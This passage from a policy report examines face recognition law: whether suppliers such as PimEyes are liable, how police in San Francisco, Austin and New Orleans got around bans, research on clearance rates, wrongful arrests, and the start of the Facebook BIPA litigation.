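| Meta (glasses) | No, it supplied video, not faceprints | No, the part was sound | No |
| PimEyes | Probably, if a court has jurisdiction | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| Language model developer | No, the model read text | No | No |
| FastPeopleSearch | No | Unlikely, it supplies information | Probably not |
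| The students | Uncertain | Unlikely, they sold nothing | Liable for the act itself |

PimEyes is the only supplier with a serious problem under BIPA, because it computes faceprints and keeps them on its own servers. Biometric Update's *Amazon immune to BIPA this time, biometric privacy suit filed against PimEyes* reports a BIPA suit filed against the company in 2023. But PimEyes has moved between countries, and a plaintiff would have to show that the violation happened mainly in Illinois. The students never held a faceprint, so the Samsung test favors them, although the Macy's ruling suggests that asking another company to run the search might be enough to make them liable.

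Product liability fits badly because every part of I-XRAY worked, and the system identified people as its builders intended. If a company sold finished glasses of this kind in Europe and a stalker used them to injure someone, the victim could argue that a product that lets any buyer find a stranger's home is unsafe by design. The suppliers of the parts would answer that the integrator designed the product.

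The copyright analogy also applies only if someone has committed a wrong for the company to contribute to. Hartzog thought that Massachusetts does not forbid identifying a person with face recognition. If that is correct, a supplier there would have no illegal act to answer for, however much it knew. In a state that did forbid it, the claim against PimEyes would depend on how the company presents itself. PimEyes advertises searches for one's own face, which are lawful, so a plaintiff claiming inducement would have to prove that the advertising was a pretense.

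### Should suppliers be liable more often?

The best reason to widen liability is that suppliers can sometimes prevent the harm cheaply and can pay damages when they don't, while two students working on a four-day project can do neither. AWS could have built a single consent screen into Rekognition for every customer. The threat of damages would also give PimEyes a reason to start checking whose face a user is uploading.

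Courts have occasionally gone this far for sellers of personal information. In 1999 a man paid Docusearch, an internet investigation service, to find Amy Boyer's Social Security number and workplace. He then drove there and killed her. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003) the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that such a seller owes reasonable care to the person whose information it sells, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable. FastPeopleSearch supplies the same sort of information for free. But it has no client to question, and a court might treat a public listing differently from a report on one person.

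The main objection is that most suppliers can't tell a harmful use from an ordinary one unless they watch their customers closely. A language model developer that had to prevent every tool like I-XRAY would need to inspect what people ask and why, which would itself be a considerable invasion of privacy. Goldman's worry about AWS applies more strongly here, because reading a web page to find a name is something millions of people ask models to do every day.

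Damages can also be far out of proportion to what a supplier earns. If a supplier charges a tenth of a cent to analyze an image, one award of $1,000 would equal its revenue from a million images. Some suppliers would add safeguards, but others would stop serving small customers or leave the state, and customers with lawful uses would lose the service too.

Wider liability would also push builders toward parts that no company supplies. If a stalker runs a free face recognition network at home, the victim has no supplier worth suing, but the stalker would still need an index of faces to search. PimEyes maintains such an index and runs every search itself, so it could refuse a search. The argument for liability is therefore much stronger for PimEyes than for Meta or a language model developer.

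## Do bans on police face recognition stop police from using it?

Neither BIPA nor Clearview's settlement with the ACLU stops police outside Illinois from using face recognition, so cities that wanted to stop their own officers had to ban it themselves. San Francisco was the first, in 2019. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police use, according to a trade group's count reported in a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, 2024).

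About 18 cities had banned police face recognition by the end of 2020, the year of the George Floyd protests. Five more municipalities followed in 2021 and none in the next two years, while some places repealed their bans, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. States have mostly chosen narrower limits. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted fifteen states with such laws by the end of 2024. Oregon passed the first in 2017, and it covered only police body cameras.

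A police ban restricts use of the software only by the city's own employees. The software stays on sale, and everyone else who has it can still run searches. In most documented cases of evasion, police got one of those other people to do the search.

### What the bans forbid

The simplest ban prohibits a police department from buying or using face recognition. EFF warned that this is not enough, because city employees "could just ask others to use the technology for them." It advised cities to also prohibit their agencies from acquiring or using face recognition results.

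The City of Austin's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) bars city employees from using face recognition or "information obtained" from it, but lets the city manager approve exceptions for an imminent threat or danger. San Francisco's ordinance also covers requests to outsiders, and the city's police spokesman conceded that such requests had violated it.

New Orleans replaced its ban in 2022 with a list of conditions. Police may use face recognition to search for a specific suspect in a violent crime, but not as a "surveillance tool" for tracking people in public, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). For each search, they must send a still image to a state fusion center, an office where several law enforcement agencies share intelligence. Trained examiners there run the search and report a match only if at least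 two of them agree. Police must also report their searches to the city council.

### Asking another department to search

San Francisco police asked outside agencies for at least five face searches after the ban took effect. Two officers sent photos of suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases to a fusion center in 2020 and 2021, and one of them also asked the police in neighboring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. The department disclosed the five cases in an annual report on surveillance technology that the city requires.

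Austin's officers had more success, receiving the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that subscribed to Clearview. Between May 2022 and January 2024 they emailed Leander at least six times to ask for a search. In at least seven other cases Leander sent results, though it isn't clear that anyone in Austin had asked for them. One Austin detective wrote that his robbery unit had referred him to a Leander officer who could run face recognition searches. "That's him! Thank you very much," another officer replied to a set of photos, and prosecutors later charged the man in them with aggravated assault.

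Austin's ban failed because nobody outside the two departments saw the emails until MacMillan obtained them through public records requests and confidential sources. The wording was not the problem, because the resolution already covered both the requests for searches and the results.

Clearview might have been able to stop the practice. It forbids police customers from sharing their access with anyone outside their agency, and in 2023 it told them it would restrict a feature for exporting search results. The Leander officer appears to have pasted pictures into emails instead. Clearview could have looked for an unusual number of searches from one small suburb, but 13 extra searches in 20 months would hardly have stood out.

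Police can also receive a face recognition match they did not request. In 2020 San Francisco police charged a man with illegally firing a gun after the regional fusion center identified him by face recognition. The department said it had not asked for the search and had identified him by other means. The center's director, Mike Sena, told MacMillan that his analysts always share such leads, and that if a lead pointed to a murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it."

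Chesa Boudin, formerly San Francisco's district attorney, went further and said the city's police commonly sent flyers with suspects' pictures to other departments, which might then run the pictures through their own software. The San Francisco police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory," and nobody has published proof of a deliberate practice. But it could happen without any plan, because a city that publishes a suspect's photo can't control who runs it through face recognition. When the FBI posted photos of people at the US Capitol riot in January 2021, Miami police assigned two detectives to run them through Clearview, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021).

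### When the text leaves room

The Markup examined 17 bans and found gaps in them. Some of the gaps were obvious when the bans passed. During Pittsburgh's debate in 2020, council member Ricky Burgess pointed out that the city's police already used face recognition through the state of Pennsylvania. "We have no control over it whatsoever," he said, and he called the bill window dressing.

San Francisco's ordinance has a different kind of gap, because it bans face recognition outright but only regulates other surveillance technology. During the 2020 protests, police allegedly watched live footage from 400 cameras belonging to a business association for about a week. Lawyers from EFF and the ACLU sued on behalf of protesters, and a court examined the gap in that case.

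The city replied in its brief that police had already obtained access to those cameras in June 2019, a month before the ordinance took effect (City and County of San Francisco, 2021). The judge ruled for the city in February 2022. He read the ordinance as letting departments keep using technology they already had until the city passed a separate ordinance to govern it, which it had not done (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Williams v. San Francisco*). The plaintiffs also lost on appeal. A face recognition ban with a similar clause would let a department keep using its old system until the council passed such an ordinance.

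### A private network in New Orleans

In New Orleans, police got live face recognition from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches. In early 2023 Bryan Lagarde, the former police officer who runs it, used an $87,000 bequest to start adding cameras that can recognize faces from about 700 feet away. The network now has about 200 of them. Lagarde connected them to a database built partly from police mug shots and to an app that some officers installed on their phones. When a camera matched a passerby to someone on Lagarde's list of wanted people, the app sent those officers the name and location.

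Lagarde has no contract with the city, and the police could not search the system or edit the list. Project NOLA says its face recognition cameras had contributed to at least 34 arrests by May 2025. Nobody can verify that figure, and a police sergeant told the Post that Lagarde sometimes overstates his technology's role. The Post found at least four people whom police had arrested with the system's help and charged only with nonviolent crimes, even though the city's rules limit face recognition to violent crimes. Officers did not mention the matches in most of the arrest reports the Post obtained, and the department included none of the cases in its reports to the council.

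The legal route was much less productive. Police made 13 official searches between October 2022 and July 2023. Biometric Update found that five returned a possible name, two of which were bad matches, and that none of the 13 led to an arrest. By 2025 the legal route had helped in only one case that led to an arrest. Investigators complained that it took too long.

That contrast probably explains much of what happened, since officers have a strong reason to use a quick process that helps over a careful one that rarely does. The officers here were evading strict conditions rather than a ban, so replacing a ban with such conditions doesn't remove the temptation to evade. The city could have made its process faster, but much of the delay may come from having two examiners check each face, which protects innocent people from wrongful arrest.

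Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the automatic alerts in April 2025, about two months after the Post began asking for records. Lagarde's staff still received the alerts and passed suspects' locations to the police by phone, text and email. Two council members proposed an ordinance that would have authorized the police to keep using the system (Agaro, *Project Dystopia*, 2025). One of them withdrew it in August 2025 (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025), so the 2022 rules stayed in force.

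Officers were still sending photos to Lagarde that November, according to emails that Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained under public records law. Stanley (2026) reported on the emails in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*. In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account. Wollenweber said the department had never ordered officers to stop. Stanley works for the ACLU, which wants the system shut down, and he acknowledges that he has no proof of use after November. But Lagarde said in December that he still sent the police "unsolicited" tips (Michigan Public, *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, 2025).

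When Wollenweber filed complaints against the officers, the department dismissed them, saying that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition. Jason Williams, the city's district attorney, had made a similar argument to the Post, comparing Lagarde's tips to a call from a "Miss Johnson" who looks out of her window and thinks she sees a crime.

The comparison works for a really unprompted tip. Police have always been free to listen to a neighbor, and few people would want them to ignore a warning about an armed man because a computer had recognized him. But a neighbor doesn't compare every passing face with a list of suspects, and detectives don't usually send her photos of people to look for. Under the department's reading of the rule, police could get any search they wanted as long as someone else ran it, so the rule would prohibit very little.

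Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government system because the people who host the cameras can unplug them. That gives a Bourbon Street bar owner some power, but gives none to the people walking past. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, pointed out that a private group doesn't have to give its matches to the defense, even when they could be critical evidence in court.

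### Recognizing clothes instead of faces

A 2024 theft case in New Orleans shows how police can start without a clear picture of a suspect's face. A detective looking for a cellphone thief sent Lagarde stills from the city's own cameras. According to the Post, Lagarde used a clothing recognition tool to find earlier footage of the same person, which showed the man's face more clearly. Face recognition then returned a possible name. The detective compared the man with photos on social media and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde added the man to his watch list, and a few days later a camera detected him in the French Quarter.

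The clothing tool did not identify anyone, and a ban that defines the technology by faces would not cover it, but its output provided the input for the face search. Even in a city where nobody ran the face search, police could use clothing or build to follow a person from camera to camera to a car or front door, and get the person's name from there.

This gap is difficult to close with a definition. Some cities have looked beyond faces, including Portland, Maine, which justified its ban by the harm from "facial recognition and other biometric surveillance." That phrase might extend to the way a person walks, but not to clothing such as a red jacket, which is not biometric. A ban on any software that finds a person in video would cover searches by clothing, but it would also stop a detective from using a simple filter to skip empty footage after a murder. Legislators could instead distinguish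 between searching one recording of a crime scene and following a person across many cameras, which is probably the distinction that matters.

### Federal agents and Mobile Fortify

A city's ban does not bind federal agents. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face or fingerprints and compares them with several government databases. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued over immigration enforcement around the city. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the scanning along with patrols and warrantless arrests.

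The complaint alleges that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025, which would be roughly 450 times a day, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. It also alleges that the government keeps every scan for 15 years, including scans of US citizens, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. These claims come from the government's opponent in a lawsuit. But a video shows agents using face recognition on teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois, as Rivera, Markoff and colleagues (2026) reported in *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors*.

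The suit has not restricted the app. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed it because the plaintiffs had filed too late and had not established standing, a harm of their own that entitles them to sue. The dismissal therefore leaves open whether the scans are legal. The plaintiffs have until February 1, 2027, to file again, according to The Chicago Focal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026).

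A city can still decide what it collects. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said plans for a city-owned face recognition network in New Orleans had stalled because people feared state or federal agencies would take control of it. That fear seems reasonable given what happened in San Francisco. Agencies from outside California ran more than 1.6 million searches of the city's license plate reader data, including at least 19 related to ICE, in violation of state law, according to 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*.

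### Who can enforce a ban

Nobody appears to have reported a fine, suspension or dismissal for an illegal face search in San Francisco, Austin or New Orleans. San Francisco's police department said its internal investigators had examined all five cases, but refused to say whether it had disciplined anyone, calling that a personnel matter. The city imposed no consequences on the department. Austin's police promised a review and seem never to have published the result. Some officers may have received private reprimands, but these do little to deter others.

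San Francisco has the strongest enforcement provision of the three on paper, because it lets private people sue. They must first notify the city and can sue only if the department doesn't correct the violation within 30 days, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). If they win, the city pays their lawyers. The 30-day period makes more sense for a missing document, which a department can still supply, than for a face search that an officer ran two years ago, where the only available correction may be a promise not to do it again.

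Secure Justice, a nonprofit that monitors police surveillance, used this provision to sue the city in 2024. It alleges that the police broke the ban by outsourcing searches to Daly City and the fusion center. It also alleges that they failed for four years to submit 42 required policies on their surveillance equipment, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*, which reports six admitted breaches of the ban. Brian Hofer, the group's director, who helped draft the ordinance, said the police had ignored every letter asking them to correct a violation. In mid-2026 he said the case was still going on, and there had apparently been no ruling on the outsourced searches.

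Matt Dorsey, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, wants to make such suits harder to bring. In September 2025 he introduced a bill to repeal the provision that awards legal fees to winners, The Voice of San Francisco reported. He said the provision had encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits" and let Hofer profit from a law he had helped write. EFF replied that residents usually can't enforce the law without a lawyer, and that officials often don't want to report their colleagues.

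Dorsey has a point about incentives, since a group that drafts a complicated law and then collects fees for enforcing it has a reason to keep the law complicated. But the fees go only to plaintiffs who win, and the police have admitted to the outsourced searches. His bill was still pending in 2026, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in megabill could lead to more surveillance in SF*. The city was also considering auditing surveillance technology every five years instead of every year, although the previous year's auditors had complained that no city body was formally assigned to monitor its use.

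Criminal courts could strengthen bans by throwing out cases in which police found the suspect through an illegal face recognition search. Detectives would then have their own reason to obey. Boudin said he was wary of prosecuting cases that might depend on such a search. In Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues SFPD for Violating Facial Recognition Ban*, Hofer argued that prosecutors might have to drop cases in which police had concealed one from the defense. But cases can be dropped or thrown out for this reason only if someone discovers the search. MacMillan found that prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about a match, because police treat it as a lead rather than as evidence.

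Court cases that began with face recognition searches can continue after police stop using the technology. Milwaukee's police department ended its use, but some cases from its earlier searches were still in court in 2026.

### Have bans reduced the number of searches?

The documented cases prove that police evaded the bans, but not how often. San Francisco's five searches come from the police department's own report, and most of Austin's 13 come from emails with one suburb. Those records would probably not include an officer who telephoned a friend in another department or uploaded a suspect's picture to PimEyes from a personal phone.

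These numbers are easier to interpret alongside those from a city that allowed face recognition searches. New Orleans is the closest available comparison because its police had to count their official searches.

| City | Rule | Known searches | Period | Approximate yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | Ban | 5 | About 4 years | 1 |
| Austin | Ban | 13 | 20 months | 8 |
| New Orleans, official searches only | Allowed with conditions | 13 | 9 months | 17 |

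To match New Orleans' official rate, San Francisco's police would have had to hide about 13 searches for every one they disclosed. Matching it per resident would have required hiding even more, since San Francisco has about twice as many people. Hiding that many searches is possible but would have involved many officers in several departments. Austin's rate is nearly half that of New Orleans, though Austin is also a much larger city.

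New Orleans is a poor stand-in for a city without restrictions. Its official process was slow, and its officers had Project NOLA as an alternative, so the figure of 17 a year is probably far below the number of searches a department with its own Clearview account would run. A better study would compare Austin or San Francisco with similar cities that log every search, starting before the ban.

On this evidence, bans have probably greatly reduced routine searches. A detective with an account can try a blurry picture in seconds, but a detective in Austin had to find someone in Leander who could help, write to him, and leave a record of breaking the rules. That would discourage many searches in minor cases. The known requests in San Francisco and Austin were mostly about robberies, stabbings and assaults, which fits this explanation. However, journalists may also have learned more about serious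 cases because those reach court.

The bans have been much less effective against officers determined to identify someone. They also seem to have limited searches of single photos more than the New Orleans conditions limited live tracking, where one willing private group was enough to cover the French Quarter. At least 19 cities and four states explicitly bar their police from using face recognition live, according to the trade group's 2025 count. Those rules could fail as the New Orleans conditions did if "use" does not include receiving alerts from someone else's system.

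### Wording that closes the gaps

Each route around a ban calls for different wording, and some would remain open under any city ordinance.

| Route | Wording that would cover it | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another agency searches on request | Forbid requests and any use of the results | Austin had this, and officers asked anyway |
| Another agency sends a name unasked | Require officers to record it and tell the defense | An officer can't forget the name |
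| A private network sends alerts | Define "use" to include sending photos to outsiders and receiving alerts | Staff can telephone instead |
| The department keeps an old system | Set a date by which it must stop | The council can extend the date |
| Software follows clothing or build | Cover tracking a person across cameras by any feature | Hard to separate from ordinary video review |
| Federal agents use their own app | None that a city can write | The city can only limit the data it holds and shares |

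An absolute ban on using unrequested names would be the hardest of these to defend, because a city would struggle to explain why its detectives must ignore a fusion center's message that correctly identifies a murder suspect. Austin's exception for imminent danger would cover some of these cases, but not a murder from last year. Requiring officers to record and disclose the tip would let them investigate while showing that the name came from another agency. However, a department could come to rely on other agencies' tips and still say that it had a ban.

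Requiring police to disclose face recognition searches to the defense would probably do more to enforce bans than any change to the definitions. Reporters and nonprofits discovered the searches in Austin and the alerts in New Orleans years after they began. Defense lawyers can ask in every case how the police got a name, and their clients have a direct interest in the answer. The requirement would have to cover searches by outsiders, or Project NOLA's matches would stay hidden. Judges would also need the power to exclude evidence when an officer concealed a search.

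## What do police bans do to crime-solving and wrongful arrests?

If bans stopped most routine face searches, police should have solved somewhat fewer crimes and arrested fewer innocent people who happened to look like a suspect. A few researchers have tried to measure the first effect, but their data are thin. Nobody seems to have measured the second, although lawyers and journalists have counted some of the wrongful arrests that followed face searches.

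### Clearance rates after a ban

A clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police close, usually by arresting and charging someone. In the conference paper *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, Kim and Joo (2025) found a statistically significant decrease in clearance rates, one that chance alone would rarely produce, in places that had fully banned police face recognition. The decrease was about the same across races and genders. The abstract does not give the size of the decrease.

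Kim and Joo say the uniform effect challenges the assumption that the technology is biased. That is a weak inference, because a clearance counts an arrest whether or not police caught the right person. Jones (2026) recounts in *The Face of Criminality* how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shop's surveillance footage. Arrests like his can raise the clearance rate, so a ban that prevented them would lower the rate slightly and look harmful.

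Students have done much of the other research on bans. Latkowski's Georgetown thesis, *Facing Facts* (2024), examined how bans affect policing. Taliaferro's University of Virginia undergraduate thesis, *Facing the Facts* (2025), examined whether bans affect crime itself, since criminals might take more risks if they thought police were less likely to identify them.

Taliaferro mainly used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in cities without a ban from the change over the same period in cities with one. If a crime rate rose by 5 incidents in cities with a ban and by 3 in cities without one, the estimated effect of the ban would be an increase of 2. The method works only if the two groups would have changed equally without the ban.

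The thesis covers 293 Massachusetts cities and towns, eight of which passed bans between June 2019 and December 2021. Taliaferro found no significant effect on 11 of 12 measures of crime. Vandalism rose by about 4.2 incidents per 100,000 residents a month, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a decrease of 0.7 to an increase of 9.2. The increase is significant only at the looser 10 percent level, where twelve tests would produce about one false positive on average.

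The null results also don't show that bans are harmless. The estimate for robbery was almost exactly zero, but its interval ran from a 42 percent fall to a 40 percent rise, relative to the eight cities' average before their bans. Eight cities are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction.

Some of the eight bans may also have changed nothing. Taliaferro checked records the ACLU had obtained of requests to search the state's driver's license photos. Officers in Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville had made requests. There were none from Northampton, Easthampton, Springfield or Worcester, though officers there could have used another system.

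Taliaferro also compared crime just before and just after bans in 14 cities around the country. The results changed direction depending on how many days the comparison included. The thesis dates Springfield's ban to February 2020 in one table and February 2021 in another, a serious problem because the method relies on knowing the exact day.

### The pandemic and the loss of officers

Most bans began at about the same time as the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder. Taliaferro ended some of the analysis in March 2020 to exclude the pandemic, but only about half of the Massachusetts bans existed by then.

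A difference-in-differences study can correct for a shock that affects every city equally, but not for one that hits the cities with bans harder, which probably happened. Minneapolis banned face recognition in February 2021, nine months after one of its officers murdered George Floyd. Such a city might lose detectives, public cooperation and face recognition within a year, and a study would attribute the whole decline in solved cases to the ban.

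The Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund, a group that supports police officers, offers a rival explanation in *More Policing, Less Murder* (2025), which attributes historically low clearance rates to demoralized officers making fewer stops and arrests and to experienced officers quitting. The group has an interest in blaming critics of the police. But it would presumably have been happy to blame face recognition bans too, and its explanation doesn't depend on them.

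### How large could the effect be?

The number of face searches police would run limits how many cases a ban can leave unsolved. Suppose a city has 20,000 reported crimes a year, and one face search in five solves a case that police would not otherwise have solved. That rate is generous compared with New Orleans, where early official searches led to no arrests.

| Searches a year | Extra cases solved | Effect on the clearance rate |
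| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 (New Orleans' official rate) | 3.4 | 0.02 percentage points |
| 100 (roughly Detroit in 2023) | 20 | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 (invented) | 200 | 1 point |

Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports nine searches in 2025, down 91 percent from 2023. With so few searches, a ban could hardly have a noticeable effect on the city's overall clearance rate.

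If the decrease Kim and Joo reported is several points, then either police had been running far more searches than these cities logged, or something else caused most of the drop. Unlogged searches are a real possibility, since Boston said its police had never used face recognition and the ACLU's records showed that they had.

The effect could also be concentrated in the most serious cases. If the invented city had 100 murders a year and used all 17 searches on them, the same success rate would raise the clearance rate for murder by 3.4 percentage points. Solving three or four more murders matters a great deal, even though the change would be hard to see in a clearance rate that also includes minor crimes such as bicycle theft.

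### Cities that adopted face recognition

Many more cities have adopted face recognition than have banned it, so studies of adoption have more data. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020, using a form of difference-in-differences based on their different adoption dates. It links the technology to lower rates of homicide and felony violence, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offenses. The summary doesn't give the size of these effects.

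This is probably the best evidence that bans have a downside. But the reductions were greater in cities that adopted the technology earlier, when the software was much worse, which is puzzling. Perhaps those departments had more time to learn how to use it. But a department that bought face recognition early may also have bought better cameras and databases, and these could have reduced violence without it.

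Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) reached a less favorable conclusion about race. Using 2016 data from 1,136 cities, they compared cities with the technology to otherwise similar cities without it. Police use of the technology was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. Both findings could be correct, since the 268-city result on disparities concerned only violent offenses. But data from a single year can't show whether the disparity existed before police adopted the software.

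In a thesis, Gao compared Chicago with Milwaukee and found no link between face recognition and homicide, robbery, assault or theft. Because the comparison covers only two cities, any other difference between them could hide an effect or be mistaken for one.

RAND's *Practical Approach to Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement* (2025) concludes that the benefits "have yet to be measured and weighed" against the risks, which still seems right. Bans have probably kept police from solving some cases, particularly violent crimes where a camera recorded a clear face and detectives had little other evidence, but nobody has a credible estimate of how many.

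### The known wrongful arrests

The count of wrongful arrests has grown as more people have come forward. A Washington Post investigation had confirmed eight in the United States by January 2025, seven of them arrests of Black people (Fortune, *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias*, 2025). By June 2026 the ACLU knew of at least fifteen (Recording Law, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2026).

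The true number is almost certainly higher, because police often don't tell defendants that a face search led to them. The Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants in New York, says it has seen seven such arrests in five years. Either the ACLU's list is missing some of these, or one organization in one city found nearly half of the country's known cases. New York probably doesn't have half of all cases, even with the country's largest police force, so the second possibility would suggest that cases elsewhere are being missed.

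We can't calculate an error rate from the count because nobody knows how many searches American police run. The count also doesn't show how many of these people police would have arrested anyway, for example because a witness picked out the wrong face, and it leaves out suspects whom a match helped to clear.

The individual cases are more informative because they show what went wrong. The fifteenth person on the ACLU's list is Dillon, a Fort Myers man whom police accused of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant left out that the picture he had searched with was poor, that license plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county around that time, and that Dillon's features differed from the suspect's. If so, police already had the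 information that should have stopped them. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, likewise blames officers for treating possible matches as probable cause, the level of evidence the US Constitution requires for an arrest.

Some wrongful arrests would still happen under a simple ban on police use of facial recognition. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after the Peppermill casino's own system matched his face. A ban would have helped him only if it had also covered matches from outside organizations and the officers had obeyed it.

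### A detective in Kentucky and a watchdog in New York

On November 6, 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky gave police officers a personal reason to be careful with face recognition. Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, for arresting him in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Osorio says Kilmer relied only on a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank.

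Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

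A ruling this early in a case doesn't establish what Kilmer did, and other courts can disagree with it. Still, it adds the prospect of a financial penalty, which written policies lack. Florence's policy already treated a match only as a lead, according to the complaint, and under a 2025 model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities, face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. If Osorio wins damages, though, the city may pay them, as cities often do for their officers.

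The ruling leaves open how much corroboration is enough. An officer might show the matched photo to a witness, who agrees that it looks like the thief. The witness's agreement is weak corroboration, because the software selected the photo for its resemblance to the thief.

The evidence from New York is a report published on November 17, 2026 by the inspector general for the police at the city's Department of Investigation. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* says that the NYPD largely complies with a 2020 city law on disclosing surveillance technology. But the inspector general found gaps in the NYPD's training, oversight and record keeping for face recognition.

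The report includes a letter from Legal Aid about Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, and his lawyer says prosecutors continued the case even after she offered evidence that he had been elsewhere.

The inspector general reviewed the department's procedures, so the findings can't show how often its matches are wrong. The account of Williams' case comes from his lawyers, who want tighter limits. But poor records are a problem for the police too, because a department that doesn't track its searches can't prove that they solve crimes.

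### What police and their critics argue

The police's best argument against a ban is that they could have avoided most of these wrongful arrests without one. Checking Williams's height would have cleared him. If officers had to find independent evidence before every arrest, they could keep using the leads and avoid most of the mistakes. Giving up those leads would hurt victims of violence, who often live in the neighborhoods with the most unsolved crime.

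Police chiefs also point to falling murder rates, which are weaker evidence. London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per resident on record, and its police commissioner, Mark Rowley, gave face recognition part of the credit, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. He also credited skilled detectives and work against organized crime, and nobody has separated the effects of the three.

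Civil liberties groups reply that officers in Florence and elsewhere already had rules about corroboration and allegedly ignored them. Their more fundamental objection is that the technology is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not," as Guariglia (2025) writes for EFF in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*. Police could use error-free software to identify everyone at a protest. Studies of clearance rates can't answer this objection, because it is about what police could do with a system that works.

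### Why New Orleans and Virginia replaced their bans

In both places, lawmakers changed course during a rise in violent crime, with little evidence about face recognition itself. New Orleans recorded 67 percent more homicides over two years than in the two years before (Dave, 2022, *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*). The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, told reporters that his department needed technology to solve these crimes. The increase is weak evidence about the ban's effect, because the ban had been in force for only part of that period and murder had risen across the country.

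At the council's hearing in July 2022, a police official admitted that he didn't know how often the department had used face recognition before the ban, or whether it had led to any arrests. "You have no data, sitting here today, telling me that this actually works," council member Lesli Harris told him, according to Coda Story. The council voted 4 to 2 to let police request searches again, POLICE Magazine reported in *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022). The members who voted yes may have reasoned that an unproven tool was worth trying in a city with one of the highest murder rates in the country. That reasoning is defensible for an experiment, but the few official searches that followed produced little to justify it.

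Virginia's legislature replaced its ban on local police use of face recognition after one year. Dave reports that developers of the technology had stepped up their lobbying. Under the new rules, which took effect in July 2022, police may not use face recognition in real time or offer a match as probable cause for a warrant, and an officer who misuses it can be charged with a misdemeanor. The software must also be at least 98 percent accurate in a federal test, with little variation between demographic groups, according to FX Empire's *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*.

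That test measures true positives, or how often the software finds the right person. The law sets no limit on false positives, and legal scholars criticized this gap in a paper covered by Biometric Update's *Studies show US police facial recognition use is advancing*. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the real suspect is missing from the database in 300 of them. Software that always returns its closest match could find the right person in the other 700, get a perfect score on the test, and still give detectives 300 innocent people to investigate.

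## Do biometric privacy laws change what companies sell?

Rules for police, such as Virginia's accuracy test, don't stop a company from building face recognition into glasses or doorbells and selling them to everyone else. BIPA and a few similar laws might, because a company that takes faceprints without consent can owe large sums. That threat had limited effect on Clearview, which could not have paid, and on PimEyes, which is hard even to find. Meta is a better test because it is one of the richest companies in the world, has offices in the United States, and has built face recognition for the public at least twice.

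### Facebook's photo tagging

Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature computed faceprints from the photos people posted and suggested which friends to tag. In April 2015, the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow filed a class action on behalf of Illinois residents, who had never given written consent, according to the firm's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*. In August 2019 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead as a class action, which exposed Facebook to what Fortune (2019) called "potentially huge penalties." Facebook settled for $650 million, and the court approved the deal in February 2021, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins.

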